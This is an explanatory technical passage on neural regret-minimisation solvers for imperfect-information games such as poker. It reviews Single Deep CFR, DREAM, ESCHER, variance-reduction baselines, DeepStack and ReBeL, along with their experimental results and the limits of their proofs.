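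Fewer traversals per iteration slowed progress but led to the same final exploitability, presumably because the memory eventually collected enough samples to average out the noise. Linear weighting also affected only the speed of convergence. Fewer gradient steps left that speed unchanged but raised the final exploitability. Larger networks helped, up to a point. This pattern agrees with the regret bound, in which more iterations reduce the sampling term but not the term for the network's error. If a solver has stopped improving, it is therefore worth training the network for longer, or enlarging it, before collecting more hands.

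### Removing the average-strategy network

Deep CFR uses an advantage network to compute the strategy on each iteration and a second network to approximate the average of those strategies, and both networks introduce errors. Steinberger's variant, Single Deep CFR, removes the second approximation by storing the advantage network from every iteration instead of training an average-strategy network.

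Before each hand, the program draws one stored network, with probability proportional to its iteration number, and uses it for the whole hand. This procedure defines the average strategy, so no separate step is needed to weight the networks by reach probability. The opponent does not know which network is in use and cannot distinguish this procedure from playing the average strategy directly. To compute the exact probabilities at one decision, as when measuring exploitability, the program can run every stored network along the path to that decision.

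Steinberger proves that this average is exact if the advantage networks are exact. The average-strategy network has no such guarantee, because its memory holds a finite sample that may miss some situations or represent them in the wrong proportions.

Storing every network takes little space. A network with under 100,000 parameters takes up less than 400 kilobytes, so 25,000 of them would fit in ten gigabytes. In Steinberger's large poker experiment, the stored networks took up 120 megabytes, while each memory for training an average-strategy network needed about 25 gigabytes. Keeping only a random selection of the networks worked less well. In Leduc poker, it made exploitability level off and oscillate, even with room for 1,000 networks.

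Deep CFR and Single Deep CFR train their advantage networks in the same way, so Steinberger could give both algorithms the same networks and compare only how they average strategies. In Leduc poker, Single Deep CFR was less exploitable, even though the networks had more parameters than the game has states, which favoured Deep CFR. The gap was smaller in a Leduc variant with twelve ranks and up to six bets per round. Steinberger's explanation is that small errors in the action probabilities reveal less about a player's card when there are more possible cards.

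Single Deep CFR also won the matches in a version of flop hold'em with five public cards. In the same game, the average-strategy network was less accurate later in the hand. At a player's first decision, its action probabilities differed from the exact average by a total of 0.012. After five player actions, the difference was 0.175. Late decisions are rarer in the training data, and a network can play them badly even if it is accurate at the start of a hand.

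### Tuning Deep CFR with a population of solvers

Deep CFR's results depend on settings such as the learning rate, and tuning them by hand is slow. *PT-DCFR* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates the search with population-based training. Several copies of Deep CFR run in parallel with different settings and pool their samples. At regular intervals, the program measures each copy's exploitability and replaces the networks and settings of the worst copies with those of the best, making small random changes to the copied settings.

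Copying the current leaders may discard settings that would have worked better later. An extended version, P2T-DCFR, therefore also ranks the copies by how much they have improved. Each copy has a score of $1/e^2$, where $e$ is its exploitability, and the program adds up the discounted gains in this score. A drop in exploitability from 0.20 to 0.19 raises the score by about 2.7, whereas a drop from 0.10 to 0.09 raises it by about 23, so late progress counts for much more.

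Cai and colleagues measured the following exploitabilities in Leduc poker with the normal six cards, in versions with eight and ten cards, and in the bluffing game Liar's Dice:

| Method | Leduc | Leduc, 8 cards | Leduc, 10 cards | Liar's Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep CFR | 0.178 ± 0.045 | 0.185 ± 0.022 | 0.151 ± 0.021 | 0.095 ± 0.006 |
| Single Deep CFR | 0.112 ± 0.015 | 0.134 ± 0.007 | 0.141 ± 0.005 | 0.073 ± 0.004 |
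| PT-DCFR | 0.143 ± 0.019 | 0.150 ± 0.007 | 0.122 ± 0.010 | 0.087 ± 0.005 |
| P2T-DCFR | 0.098 ± 0.021 | 0.122 ± 0.004 | 0.103 ± 0.007 | 0.063 ± 0.012 |

The extended version had the lowest exploitability in all four games, and in standard Leduc its exploitability was 45% lower than plain Deep CFR's. However, Single Deep CFR achieved much of that gain without any tuning. It beat the basic population method in three of the four games, and in standard Leduc its result was within the margins of the extended version's.

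Cai and colleagues also applied their tuning to D2CFR, a Deep CFR variant by Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) that estimates the value of a situation separately from the value of each action. The extended tuning reduced D2CFR's exploitability in standard Leduc from 0.145 to 0.084, the best Leduc result in the comparison.

Pooling samples may explain more of the improvement than tuning does. In a separate test with the same computing budget, parallel sampling with a shared memory reduced Deep CFR's exploitability in Leduc from 0.100 to 0.060, which is lower than the full tuning method's 0.098 in the main comparison. However, plain Deep CFR scored 0.178 in the main comparison, so the two tests evidently used different set-ups and do not show how much tuning adds to pooling.

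The method also selects solvers by exploitability, the same measure later used to evaluate them. Picking the least exploitable of several ordinary Deep CFR runs would also lower the reported exploitability, and Cai and colleagues do not give that comparison. Measuring exploitability repeatedly is practical in Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, but in a game as large as no-limit hold'em the program would need another way to rank its solvers.

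## Learning regrets from single plays of the game

Deep CFR uses external sampling, which needs a simulator that the program can rewind to try every action at a decision. A program that learns from hands against real opponents, or from software that only runs forwards, cannot rewind. It receives the payoff only for the action it takes, so it has to use outcome sampling. Researchers call learning under these conditions model-free.

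Rewinding can be impractical even when it is possible. External sampling tries every possible move at each of the exploring player's decisions. With four decisions and 30 possible moves at each, a single traversal has to finish 810,000 lines of play, and board games with hidden pieces easily exceed that number.

### Why the samples become so large

Outcome sampling keeps the regrets correct on average by dividing each payoff by the probability of sampling it. Suppose the exploring player $i$ picks actions with a sampling strategy $\xi$, while everyone else plays normally. If a play passes through information set $I$, continues with action $a$ and ends at $z$, the estimated value of $a$ is

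$$\hat v(I,a\mid z)=\frac{1}{\pi_i^{\xi}(z[I])}\cdot\frac{\pi^{\sigma}(z[I]a\to z)}{\pi^{\xi}(z[I]\to z)}\;u_i(z).$$

The first fraction makes up for how rarely exploration reaches $I$. The second corrects for the difference between exploration and the current strategy from $I$ onwards. Their product, the importance weight, depends only on the exploring player's own choices, because the probabilities of the cards and the opponent's moves cancel.

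Those choices alone can produce high variance. Suppose the player has three actions at each of six decisions and samples them uniformly. Any particular sequence then has probability (1/3)⁶, or 1/729. The calculation divides the payoff by this probability, so a payoff of one chip counts as 729 chips at the last decision. On average, one play in 729 produces this value and the rest produce zero, so the mean is still one chip, but the variance is 728.

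A table can average out such noise over many visits, but a network has more difficulty because it fits all information sets at once by minimising squared error. An error of 729 chips on one sample adds as much to the loss as one-chip errors on 531,441 samples, so a few very large targets can dominate training.

### Correcting a sample with a baseline

The standard remedy is to guess the value of each action in advance and use the sampled play only to correct the guess. Schmid, Burch and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, adapted this idea to CFR. If $b$ is the guess, or baseline, $\xi$ the probability of sampling the action and $x$ the payoff that follows it, the corrected sample is

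$$\hat v=\begin{cases} b+\dfrac{x-b}{\xi} & \text{if the player took the action,}\\[2mm] b & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The correction leaves the mean unchanged whatever the guess. Writing $v$ for the mean of $x$,

$$\xi\Big(b+\frac{v-b}{\xi}\Big)+(1-\xi)\,b=v.$$

For example, an action might have a payoff of 2, a baseline of 1.5 and a sampling probability of 1/3. Without the baseline, the sample is 6 when the player takes the action and 0 otherwise. With the baseline, it is 1.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 3 when the player takes the action and 1.5 otherwise. The mean is 2 in both cases, but the baseline reduces the variance from 8 to 0.5.

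For a fixed payoff the variance is $(v-b)^2(1-\xi)/\xi$, so a perfect baseline removes it. A baseline lowers the variance only if it is closer to the true value than zero is. In this example, guessing −1 would raise the variance to 18.

In a game with several decisions, the program applies the correction backwards from the end of the play. It averages the corrected values at each decision over the current strategy, and this average replaces $x$ at the previous decision. Dividing by small probabilities then magnifies only the errors in the guesses, not the whole payoff. In Leduc poker, Schmid and colleagues used a running average of past values as the baseline, which reduced the variance by a factor of about a thousand. Most of the speed-up disappeared if they stopped passing corrected values back up the play, or used one baseline for all actions at a decision.

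Their baseline depended on what a player knows. *Low-Variance and Zero-Variance Baselines for Extensive-Form Games* (2019) argues that this groups together situations with different values, and gets lower variance from baselines that depend on the full history, including the opponent's hidden cards. Using those cards is legitimate because the baseline is used only during training, and the strategy the program eventually plays does not depend on it.

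Suppose player two holds the Queen in Kuhn poker and faces a bet under uniform play. With plain outcome sampling, the sampled regret for calling has a variance of 2.25. The best baseline that ignores player one's card predicts 0 for calling, halfway between winning two chips from the Jack and losing two to the King, and reduces the variance only to 2. A baseline that depends on the card correctly predicts +2 or −2 and reduces the variance to 1, the same as external sampling. This remaining variance comes entirely from not knowing which card player one will hold.

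### DREAM

A table of baselines for every history would be even larger than a regret table, so *DREAM* (Steinberger, Lerer and Brown, 2020) trains a network to supply the baselines. This history value network takes both players' information as input and estimates the payoff of each action if both continue with their current strategies. DREAM takes most of its other components from Deep CFR, including the large memory of advantage samples. It averages strategies by storing every advantage network, as Single Deep CFR does.

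The exploring player follows the current strategy with probability $1-\epsilon$ and picks a random action with probability $\epsilon$. As the current strategy changes, so does the chance of exploring any given part of the game. DREAM compensates during training by weighting each stored sample by $1/\pi_i^{\xi}(I)$, the first fraction of the importance weight. The baseline reduces the effect of the second fraction but does not change the first.

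The baseline made a large difference in Leduc poker. Single Deep CFR performed poorly with plain outcome sampling, but DREAM matched the version of Single Deep CFR that uses a rewindable simulator when both visited about the same number of game states. DREAM also needed only about a hundredth as many samples as neural fictitious self-play. In flop hold'em, DREAM again reached far lower exploitability than neural fictitious self-play. Steinberger and colleagues could only estimate exploitability in that game, which they did by training another network to beat the finished strategy.

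The extra network took little computation to train. On each iteration, training continued from the previous weights and needed few steps, because the values the network had to predict changed only slightly.

DREAM's estimates are unbiased, but its regret bound contains the factor $(|A|/\epsilon)^{d}$, where $d$ is the largest number of decisions a player can face. With three actions, six decisions and $\epsilon=0.6$, this factor is 15,625. It comes from the least likely path through the game, and the bound does not shrink when the baseline is accurate. In practice, DREAM can avoid the worst of the variance only if its value network is good, and Leduc and flop hold'em are both short games.

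### ARMAC

A program that has a history value network could also use the network's estimates directly, without correcting them with the sampled payoff. This avoids dividing by small probabilities, but any error in the estimates becomes an error in the regrets. Gruslys, Lanctot and colleagues (2020) took this approach in *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic*, with a method called ARMAC.

ARMAC stores old networks instead of old samples. On each iteration it plays many new games, and for each it picks a past iteration at random. The opponent uses its strategy from that iteration, while the learning player follows an exploratory strategy meant to cover much of the game. At each of the learning player's decisions, the value network from the same past iteration estimates the advantage of every action. A separate network, which takes only the player's own information as input, learns the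 average of these advantages.

As in Deep CFR, this average is proportional to CFR's accumulated regret because an information set gets more samples from the iterations in which the opponent's strategy often led to it. Exploration does not distort this weighting, because the learning player explores in the same way whichever past opponent the program has drawn.

ARMAC reduces variance but needs more computation, because it has to play new games against old opponents instead of reusing stored results. To limit storage, it keeps a random selection of up to 1,024 past networks. It also depends on the exploratory strategy reaching every important part of the game, so Gruslys and colleagues built a pool of candidate strategies and half of the time used the most successful one.

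ARMAC was less exploitable than neural fictitious self-play in Liar's Dice but more exploitable in Goofspiel. It clearly beat a sampled version of Regression CFR in every game tested. Gruslys and colleagues also ran ARMAC for 18 days on no-limit hold'em with four actions (fold, call, bet the pot and go all-in). They tested the result against the one-step-lookahead opponent that Lisý and Bowling had used on poker programs. ARMAC won 519 chips per hand against a version with all four actions, but lost 46, with a margin of error of 26, to a version that could only fold or call. This opponent gives only a lower limit on exploitability, so the loss to the fold-or-call version is better evidence about ARMAC's weaknesses than the large win.

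### ESCHER

McAleer, Farina and colleagues (2022), in *ESCHER*, removed importance weights in a simpler way that keeps Deep CFR's memory of samples. ESCHER also takes its estimates straight from a history value network. If $q(h,a)$ is the network's value for action $a$ at history $h$, the regret sample is

$$\hat r(I,a)=q(h,a)-\sum_{b}\sigma(I,b)\,q(h,b).$$

The exploring player always samples actions from the same fixed strategy, which in the experiments was uniform. If the values are exact, the mean of this sample over all plays, counting zero when a play misses $I$, is

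$$\mathbb E[\hat r(I,a)]=w(I)\,r(I,a),$$

where $w(I)$ is the probability that the exploring player's own choices lead to $I$. Since the sampling strategy never changes, $w(I)$ is the same on every iteration. It multiplies all accumulated regrets at $I$ by the same number, and regret matching cancels it out. DREAM has to divide by the corresponding probability because its exploration changes from one iteration to the next.

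ESCHER starts each iteration by playing games between the current strategies to collect training data for the value network. It then plays separate games with the fixed sampling strategy, computes regret samples at the exploring player's decisions and adds them to the memory. It trains a new regret network on the whole memory, and after the last iteration it trains a network for the average strategy.

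McAleer and colleagues measured the variance of the regret estimates during the first five iterations. They used phantom tic-tac-toe and two sizes of Dark Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board. In both games, players cannot see their opponent's pieces. The researchers also tested two versions of ESCHER that each restored one feature of DREAM.

| Game | ESCHER | ESCHER with baseline correction | ESCHER with reach weights | DREAM |
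|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.26 | 41 | 14 million | 46 million |
| Dark Hex, 4 × 4 | 0.18 | 130 | 310 million | 280 million |
| Dark Hex, 5 × 5 | 0.13 | 330 | 200,000 | 530 million |

These ratios overstate the benefit, because the estimates are on different scales. Suppose exploration reaches an information set in one play out of 243. Reach weights multiply the samples there by 243 and their variance by about 59,000, but they also multiply the mean by 243. With a fixed sampling strategy, a table would produce the same sequence of strategies with or without the weights. In tests with tables and exact values, ESCHER had far lower variance than DREAM and plain outcome sampling but only similar exploitability. The gain is specific to networks, which learn more easily when targets from different parts of the game have similar sizes.

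With neural networks, ESCHER and DREAM were about equal in phantom tic-tac-toe, and ESCHER's lead grew with the size of the game. In dark chess, where players see only part of the board, ESCHER won over 90% of its games against both DREAM and neural fictitious self-play. However, both opponents played no better than random. McAleer and colleagues gave all three methods only the current view of the board, without the earlier moves, and did not expect strong play from any of them. The result shows that ESCHER can learn something in a game where the other two failed to, but it does not show that ESCHER comes close to equilibrium.

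ESCHER's regret bound grows with the inverse of the smallest $w(I)$. In the example with three actions and six decisions, uniform sampling reaches a particular last decision with probability 1/243, so the bound contains a factor of 243. ESCHER still gets few samples from rare situations, although those samples are no longer huge. In theory, the best sampling strategy would visit all information sets equally often, but finding one in a large game is an open problem.

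Value errors add bias. If every value is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, the average regret can rise by up to $|\mathcal I_i|\,\epsilon$. This bias need not shrink over time, because the error recurs on every iteration. McAleer and colleagues' formula instead adds the amount only once, to the total regret over all iterations, so that it vanishes from the average in the long run. A value network that always overvalued folding by one chip could keep the algorithm folding for ever. In Leduc poker, errors of a tenth of a chip allow an extra regret of about 47 chips, more than three times the largest possible loss. As with Deep CFR, we can conclude little about a trained network from the guarantee.

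The bias makes an accurate value network more important in ESCHER than in DREAM, and training one takes time. In the experiments on phantom tic-tac-toe and Dark Hex, ESCHER trained its value network for 5,000 steps per iteration, as many as its regret network, on data collected only for that purpose. McAleer and colleagues list this separate data collection among the method's limitations.

### Faster update rules, and why a memory cannot imitate them

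ARMAC and ESCHER imitate plain CFR, and DREAM imitates linear CFR. The fastest tabular methods update their regrets differently. The first was CFR+, which *Search in Imperfect Information Games* credits to a hobbyist. It resets negative totals to zero after each iteration:

$$R^t(I,a)=\max\big(R^{t-1}(I,a)+r^t(I,a),\,0\big).$$

CFR+ also updates the two players in turn and gives iteration $t$ a weight of $t$ in the average strategy. *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (2014) reported that CFR+ converged more than ten times as fast as CFR, and researchers later used it to solve two-player limit hold'em.

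Discounted CFR shrinks the old total before adding the new regret:

$$R^t(I,a)=d_t\,R^{t-1}(I,a)+r^t(I,a),\qquad d_t=\frac{(t-1)^{\alpha}}{(t-1)^{\alpha}+1}.$$

This discount applies to positive totals. For negative totals, a second parameter $\beta$ replaces $\alpha$. A third, $\gamma$, controls how quickly old strategies lose weight in the average. Brown and Sandholm recommend $\alpha=3/2$, $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=2$. Setting $\beta$ to zero halves every negative total on each iteration, a milder form of CFR+'s reset.

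Predictive CFR+, from *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability* (2020), totals regrets the same way as CFR+ but adds a guess about the next regret before choosing a strategy. The usual guess is that the next regret will equal the last one, so regret matching uses $\max(R^t+r^t,0)$. If two actions have totals of 4 and 2, and their latest regrets were −2 and +2, CFR+ plays the first action two-thirds of the time. The predictive version uses 2 and 4 instead, so it plays the first action one-third of the time, reacting to the trend an iteration earlier.

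A network trained on a memory of past samples cannot reproduce the resets in CFR+. Suppose an action's regrets over three iterations are −4, +1 and +2. They sum to −1, so plain CFR does not play the action. Under CFR+ the running total goes from 0 to 1 to 3, so CFR+ does play it. If the order is +1, +2, −4, the CFR+ total ends at 0. A network trained on the three samples would predict their mean, −1/3, in both cases. Giving later samples more weight, as in linear CFR, does not help, because the resets happen at different times for different actions and information sets. Discounted CFR has the same problem, because its discount depends on the sign of the running total.

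Noise is a further problem for resets. Suppose an action is exactly as good as current play, but its first two regret samples are +6 and −6. These would normally cancel, but if negative totals are reset to zero, the total ends at 0 when the positive sample comes first and at 6 when it comes second, so noise alone creates an average regret of 3. This may be why, as Brown and Sandholm note, CFR+'s changes bring no benefit when the program samples the tree. Schmid and colleagues found that CFR+ became worthwhile once baselines had reduced the noise. In Leduc poker, CFR+ with baselines needed about 250 times fewer iterations than ordinary sampled CFR to reach the same exploitability.

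### Learning the running total

Xu and colleagues brought these update rules to neural solvers by storing the running total in a network. On each iteration, their method VR-DeepDCFR+ empties the memory of advantage samples and fills it with new ones, using DREAM's baseline correction. The regret network starts from its previous weights, and its training target is

$$\max\big(R(I,a\mid\theta^{t-1}),0\big)\,\frac{(t-1)^{\alpha}}{(t-1)^{\alpha}+1}+\bar r(I,a),$$

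where $R(I,a\mid\theta^{t-1})$ is the previous network's prediction and $\bar r$ the new sample. Learning from an earlier prediction in this way is called bootstrapping.

Suppose the previous network predicts 2 for calling and −0.5 for folding, so the current strategy always calls. In the new samples, folding would have earned 0.3 more. On the fourth iteration, with $\alpha=2$, the discount is 9/10. The target for calling is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The negative prediction for folding is reset to 0, so its target is 0 + 0.3 = 0.3, and the next strategy folds one time in seven. Without the reset, folding would have a total of 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.3 = −0.15, and the next strategy would still always call.

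The formula resets the previous prediction rather than the new total. The order hardly matters in a table, but here the new regrets are noisy samples, and the network has to average them before the reset. If the old total is 1 and the samples are +5 and −5, averaging first gives 1. Resetting each sum first would give 6 and 0, which average to 3.

The second method, VR-DeepPDCFR+, also imitates the predictive rule. It trains an additional network on only the latest advantages and adds that network's predictions to the discounted totals before regret matching. Both methods use a network for the average strategy, which gives more weight to later iterations. The history value network learns from stored moves, so it requires no extra games. Xu and colleagues chose DREAM's correction over ESCHER's direct estimates because ESCHER needs accurate values, and learning them takes a long time.

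As in Double Neural CFR, bootstrapping carries errors over from one network to the next, and nothing directly preserves the totals of information sets that the latest games missed. The discount does little to remove old errors. With $\alpha=2$, a positive error that enters the total at iteration 10 keeps about 90% of its size however long training continues, unless a reset removes it.

The method also adds up advantages instead of counterfactual regrets. Xu and colleagues describe this as a weighted form of CFR, but the weights vary between information sets as well as between iterations, which CFR's usual proof does not cover. Their two theorems establish the average value of the training samples on each iteration but do not show that the strategies converge to equilibrium, so the evidence for the method comes from its experiments.

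### Tests on small games and flop hold'em

Xu and colleagues compared methods on eight small games: Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, and two sizes each of Liar's Dice, Goofspiel and Battleship. The smallest has 12 information sets and the largest 81,027. Every method used networks with three hidden layers of 64 units and played ten million games, with four random seeds. The competing methods were DREAM, Deep CFR with outcome sampling, neural fictitious self-play and two policy gradient methods.

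The two new methods converged faster than DREAM and Deep CFR in most of the games. The policy gradient methods reached an exploitability of 0.01 in Kuhn poker but did poorly in the more complex games. VR-DeepDCFR+ took about as long to run as DREAM, so its faster convergence did not come from more computing time.

These games mainly test how quickly a method learns, not whether it can handle unfamiliar situations. Leduc poker has only 9,457 histories, so ten million plays visit most of them many times. The network has 8,192 weights between its hidden layers alone, more than the 2,808 entries that a regret table for Leduc needs at most.

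For flop hold'em, Xu and colleagues increased the number of games to 100 million and the layers to 128 units. They measured average winnings over 20,000 matches against five rule-based agents, with styles ranging from cautious to aggressive:

| Method | Average reward (chips) |
|---|---|
| Deep CFR with outcome sampling | −7.8 ± 1.4 |
| DREAM | −2.0 ± 3.1 |
| VR-DeepDCFR+ | 11.6 ± 1.2 |
| VR-DeepPDCFR+ | 11.3 ± 0.9 |

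The big blind is 100 chips, so 11.6 chips equal 116 mbb/g. The predictive version did not improve the result here. Winning against fixed, rule-based opponents does not show that a strategy is hard to exploit.

The comparison may be unfair to DREAM and Deep CFR. Both trained a new advantage network from random weights on each iteration, with only 750 training steps on batches of 2,048 samples. In flop hold'em, those steps cover at most about 15% of a full memory of ten million samples. Steinberger and colleagues had used 3,000 steps for a new network even in Leduc poker. The same 750 steps train the new methods' networks much more fully, because those networks continue from their previous weights. Xu and colleagues also searched 25 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ for their own methods and kept the ones with the lowest final exploitability, but took the competing methods' settings from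 earlier work.

The experiments left out ESCHER and ARMAC, although both are cited as related work, so the results do not show whether a corrected sample or a direct value estimate works better with the faster update rules.

In an ablation study, Xu and colleagues removed or replaced one part of VR-DeepPDCFR+ at a time and tested each variant on four games. Learning counterfactual regrets instead of advantages slowed convergence, especially in the more complex games, and so did removing the baseline. When they replaced the update rule, linear CFR converged more slowly than the full method and plain CFR more slowly still, the same order as in the tabular versions. This comparison is the best evidence that the resets, discounts and predictions help, because the rest of the method stayed the same. None of the three tests replaced bootstrapping with a memory of all past samples, so it remains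 unclear how much of the lead over DREAM comes from the update rule and how much from continued training.

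## Using a value network inside a regret-based search

The solvers described so far work out a strategy for the whole game before play begins, and extra thinking time during play does not improve it. Chess programs instead search a few moves ahead and use a value function to estimate the values of the positions where the search stops. A poker program can do the same, using CFR as the search algorithm and a value network as the value function. Researchers call this approach depth-limited solving.

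### Why a position has no fixed value

A chess position has the same value however the players reached it, but this is not true in games with hidden information. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which a win counts double if either player chose scissors. At equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%.

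Suppose player one searches one move ahead and gives each resulting position its equilibrium value. All three moves then have a value of zero, so the search has no reason to prefer the right mixture to always playing rock, which loses every round to paper. The values are misleading because player two's best reply depends on how often player one makes each move. If player one plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, the best reply leaves player one with

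$$V(r,p,s)=-\max(2s-p,\;r-2s,\;2p-2r).$$

The three terms are player two's payoffs for rock, paper and scissors. Always playing rock gives −1, an equal mixture gives −1/3, and only the equilibrium mixture gives 0. A search that uses this function instead of one number per move finds the right strategy.

Search is also possible without such a function. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) lets the opponent choose among several complete strategies at the point where the search stops. In the rock-paper-scissors variant these could be "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors", which would force player one to mix correctly. Their hold'em program ran on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory and beat two earlier top programs. However, the method needs good strategies for the opponent to choose from, and each additional one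 slows the search.

### Public belief states

The more common solution is to learn values for public belief states, which combine what all players can see with the probability of each possible private holding.

Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues explain the idea with a game in which each player holds one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, the players may not look at their own cards. On each turn, a player announces how often they would take each action with each card, and a referee who can see the cards picks an action using the probabilities for that player's card. Everyone then uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of both players' cards. The modified game has no private information, but it is strategically identical to the original as long as the players know each other's strategies. Each of its positions is a public belief state containing 104 card probabilities,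 and each move consists of 156 action probabilities.

Kuhn poker gives a smaller example. Suppose player one always bets the King, never bets the Queen and bluffs with a third of the Jacks. After a bet, someone who knows this strategy but sees no cards would assign these probabilities:

| Card | Player one holds it | Player two holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Queen | 0 | 1/2 |
| King | 3/4 | 1/8 |

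Player two's probabilities have changed before player two has acted, because player one probably has the King. In this belief state, player two loses one chip on average with the Queen, whether they call or fold. If player one always bluffed with the Jack, calling with the Queen would break even. The Queen would then be worth one chip more, even though the cards, the pot and the betting would be the same.

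In a regret-based search, the value network takes the whole belief state as input and returns a value for every hand each player might hold. On each iteration, CFR's current strategies determine the hand probabilities wherever the search stops. The network converts these into values, and CFR passes the values back up the tree and updates its regrets. The new strategies change the probabilities, so the program has to call the network again on the next iteration, whereas a chess program needs to evaluate each position only once.

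### DeepStack

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) applied this kind of search to two-player no-limit hold'em. Whenever DeepStack has to act, it solves the game again from the current situation, plays one action and discards the solution, so it does not store a strategy for the whole game.

Solving again from a belief state can produce a strategy that is easy to exploit. Suppose player two in the rock-paper-scissors variant first computes player one's strategy and, because of a small error, gets 40.1% rock, 40% paper and 19.9% scissors. The best reply to this mixture is to play paper every time. An opponent who anticipates this plays scissors and wins two points a round.

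DeepStack avoids the problem by storing the probabilities of its own hands between decisions, along with an upper limit on how much the opponent should be able to win with each possible hand. In the new search, the opponent can either accept the stored value for a hand or play on with it. DeepStack therefore looks for a strategy that gives no hand more than its stored value. In the rock-paper-scissors variant, player one's hidden move takes the place of a hand. Each move has a stored value of zero, and the equilibrium mixture is the only reply that prevents player one from averaging more than zero with any of them.

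After its own action, DeepStack replaces the stored values with those computed for that action and updates its own hand probabilities by Bayes' rule. When a new public card appears, it uses the values computed for that card and removes impossible hands. After an opponent's action, it changes neither the values nor the probabilities, so it never has to translate an unexpected bet into a nearby size. The next search starts from the actual pot.

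The search considers folding, calling, going all-in and two or three other bet sizes. In the first two of hold'em's four betting rounds it stops around the end of the round, and in the last two it continues to the end of the game. These limits leave about 10 million decision points, which one consumer graphics card solves in under five seconds.

DeepStack's main value networks have seven hidden layers of 500 units. Their inputs are the size of the pot, the public cards and the probabilities of both players' hands, with similar hands grouped into 1,000 buckets. A final calculation adjusts the output so that one player's expected gain equals the other's loss. The buckets make the estimates less precise, but DeepStack still distinguishes between all its hands when it chooses an action.

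Moravčík and colleagues trained the networks on randomly generated poker situations. To create hand probabilities, they sorted the hands by strength, divided the total probability at random between the weaker and stronger halves, and repeated this within each half until they reached single hands. They wanted to cover the unusual hand probabilities that CFR passes through during a search as well as those that occur in good play. They solved ten million situations with four public cards, which took over 175 processor-core years. They then solved one million situations with three public cards, using the network trained on the four-card situations to estimate values after the fourth card.

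In late 2016, DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professional players from 17 countries. It won 492 mbb/g, or 486 after a statistical correction for luck, with a margin of error of 40. Professionals consider 50 a sizable win rate. Eleven players completed the full 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin.

Lisý and Bowling's one-step-lookahead opponent had won several big blinds per hand from older programs, but it lost at least 350 mbb/g to DeepStack in every setting. This suggests that DeepStack is much harder to exploit than those programs, although a more sophisticated opponent might find weaknesses that this one missed.

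### ReBeL

Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues compare training on random belief states to learning Go by placing stones on the board at random. Their own method, ReBeL (Recursive Belief-based Learning), generates its training situations through self-play.

Each self-play game starts from the belief state before anyone has acted. ReBeL builds a search tree (in poker, to the end of the betting round) and solves it with CFR, using the current value network where the tree stops. The values of each hand, averaged over all CFR iterations, become a training example for the belief state at the start of the search. ReBeL then picks a belief state at the edge of the tree and starts a new search from there, continuing until the game ends. Early in training, the network's values are very inaccurate, but the last searches of each game reach real payoffs, so accurate values spread backwards from the end of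 the game.

ReBeL picks the next belief state using the strategies from a randomly chosen CFR iteration, with one player taking a random action 25% of the time. The value network needs training on the states reached this way because CFR uses the network's values on every iteration, including those with poor strategies. A second network can learn the strategies that the searches produce, which gives later searches a better starting point.

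ReBeL uses the same procedure when it plays an opponent. It picks a random iteration, acts according to that iteration's strategy and carries the resulting beliefs into the next search. In the rock-paper-scissors variant, one search might produce a strategy of always playing rock. This is safe if 40% of searches produce that strategy, because the opponent cannot know which iteration the program picked. ReBeL therefore does not need DeepStack's stored limits on the opponent's winnings.

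### What ReBeL's convergence proof assumes

The proof has two steps. The first concerns an idealised value function that returns the latest value computed for each belief state, or zero if none has been computed. If every search runs $T$ iterations of CFR, training eventually reduces this function's error to at most $C/\sqrt T$ on every belief state that could arise in play, where $C$ depends on the game. The second step shows that if a fully trained value function is accurate to within $\delta$, ReBeL's play is close to equilibrium.

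The published bound for this second step is $\delta C_1+\delta C_2/\sqrt T$, which cannot be right as printed. It would mean that a program with perfect values plays perfectly after a single CFR iteration, even though CFR's first strategy is usually uniform. The second term should not contain $\delta$, which gives a bound of the form

$$\delta C_1+\frac{C_2}{\sqrt T}.$$

The guarantee holds only if ReBeL uses the same search algorithm in play as in training, but without the random exploratory actions. The idealised value function is in effect a table, so the first step does not show that a neural network will generalise from one belief state to another. In the poker experiments, Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues also used a faster version of their search that they had not proved sound.

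### ReBeL's results

Turn endgame hold'em is no-limit hold'em in which both players automatically check or call in the first two betting rounds. It has about 2 × 10^11 information sets. ReBeL was about as exploitable in this game as tabular CFR is after about 125 iterations on the full game, and leading poker programs typically use between 100 and 1,000 iterations. In the same test, a value network trained on random belief states learned nothing useful. DeepStack had succeeded with random training situations, but it also used hand buckets and a more realistic way of generating hand probabilities.

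Training in this game covered stacks from $5,000 to $50,000 and varied the bet sizes by up to a tenth of the pot. In full no-limit hold'em, stacks ranged from $5,000 to $25,000, with a big blind of $100. ReBeL can therefore compute a strategy for a new stack size in seconds, without retraining. However, Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues measured exploitability only with $20,000 stacks, standard bet sizes and one fixed set of four public cards. The matches also used $20,000 stacks, so the results do not show how well ReBeL plays with other stacks, even within the training range.

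In full hold'em, ReBeL beat the professional Dong Kim by 165 mbb/g (standard error 69) over 7,500 hands. It also beat two former champions of the annual computer competition, Slumbot by 45 mbb/g (standard error 5) and BabyTartanian8 by 9 mbb/g (standard error 4). Human experts still chose ReBeL's bet sizes, a task that *RL-CFR* (2024) gives to a learned model.

Beating Slumbot is a fairly weak test. According to *OpenHoldem* (2020), Slumbot looks up its actions in a strategy computed in advance with CFR. A program modelled on DeepStack beat it by a large margin over 100,000 hands, but so did a program that followed hand-written rules.

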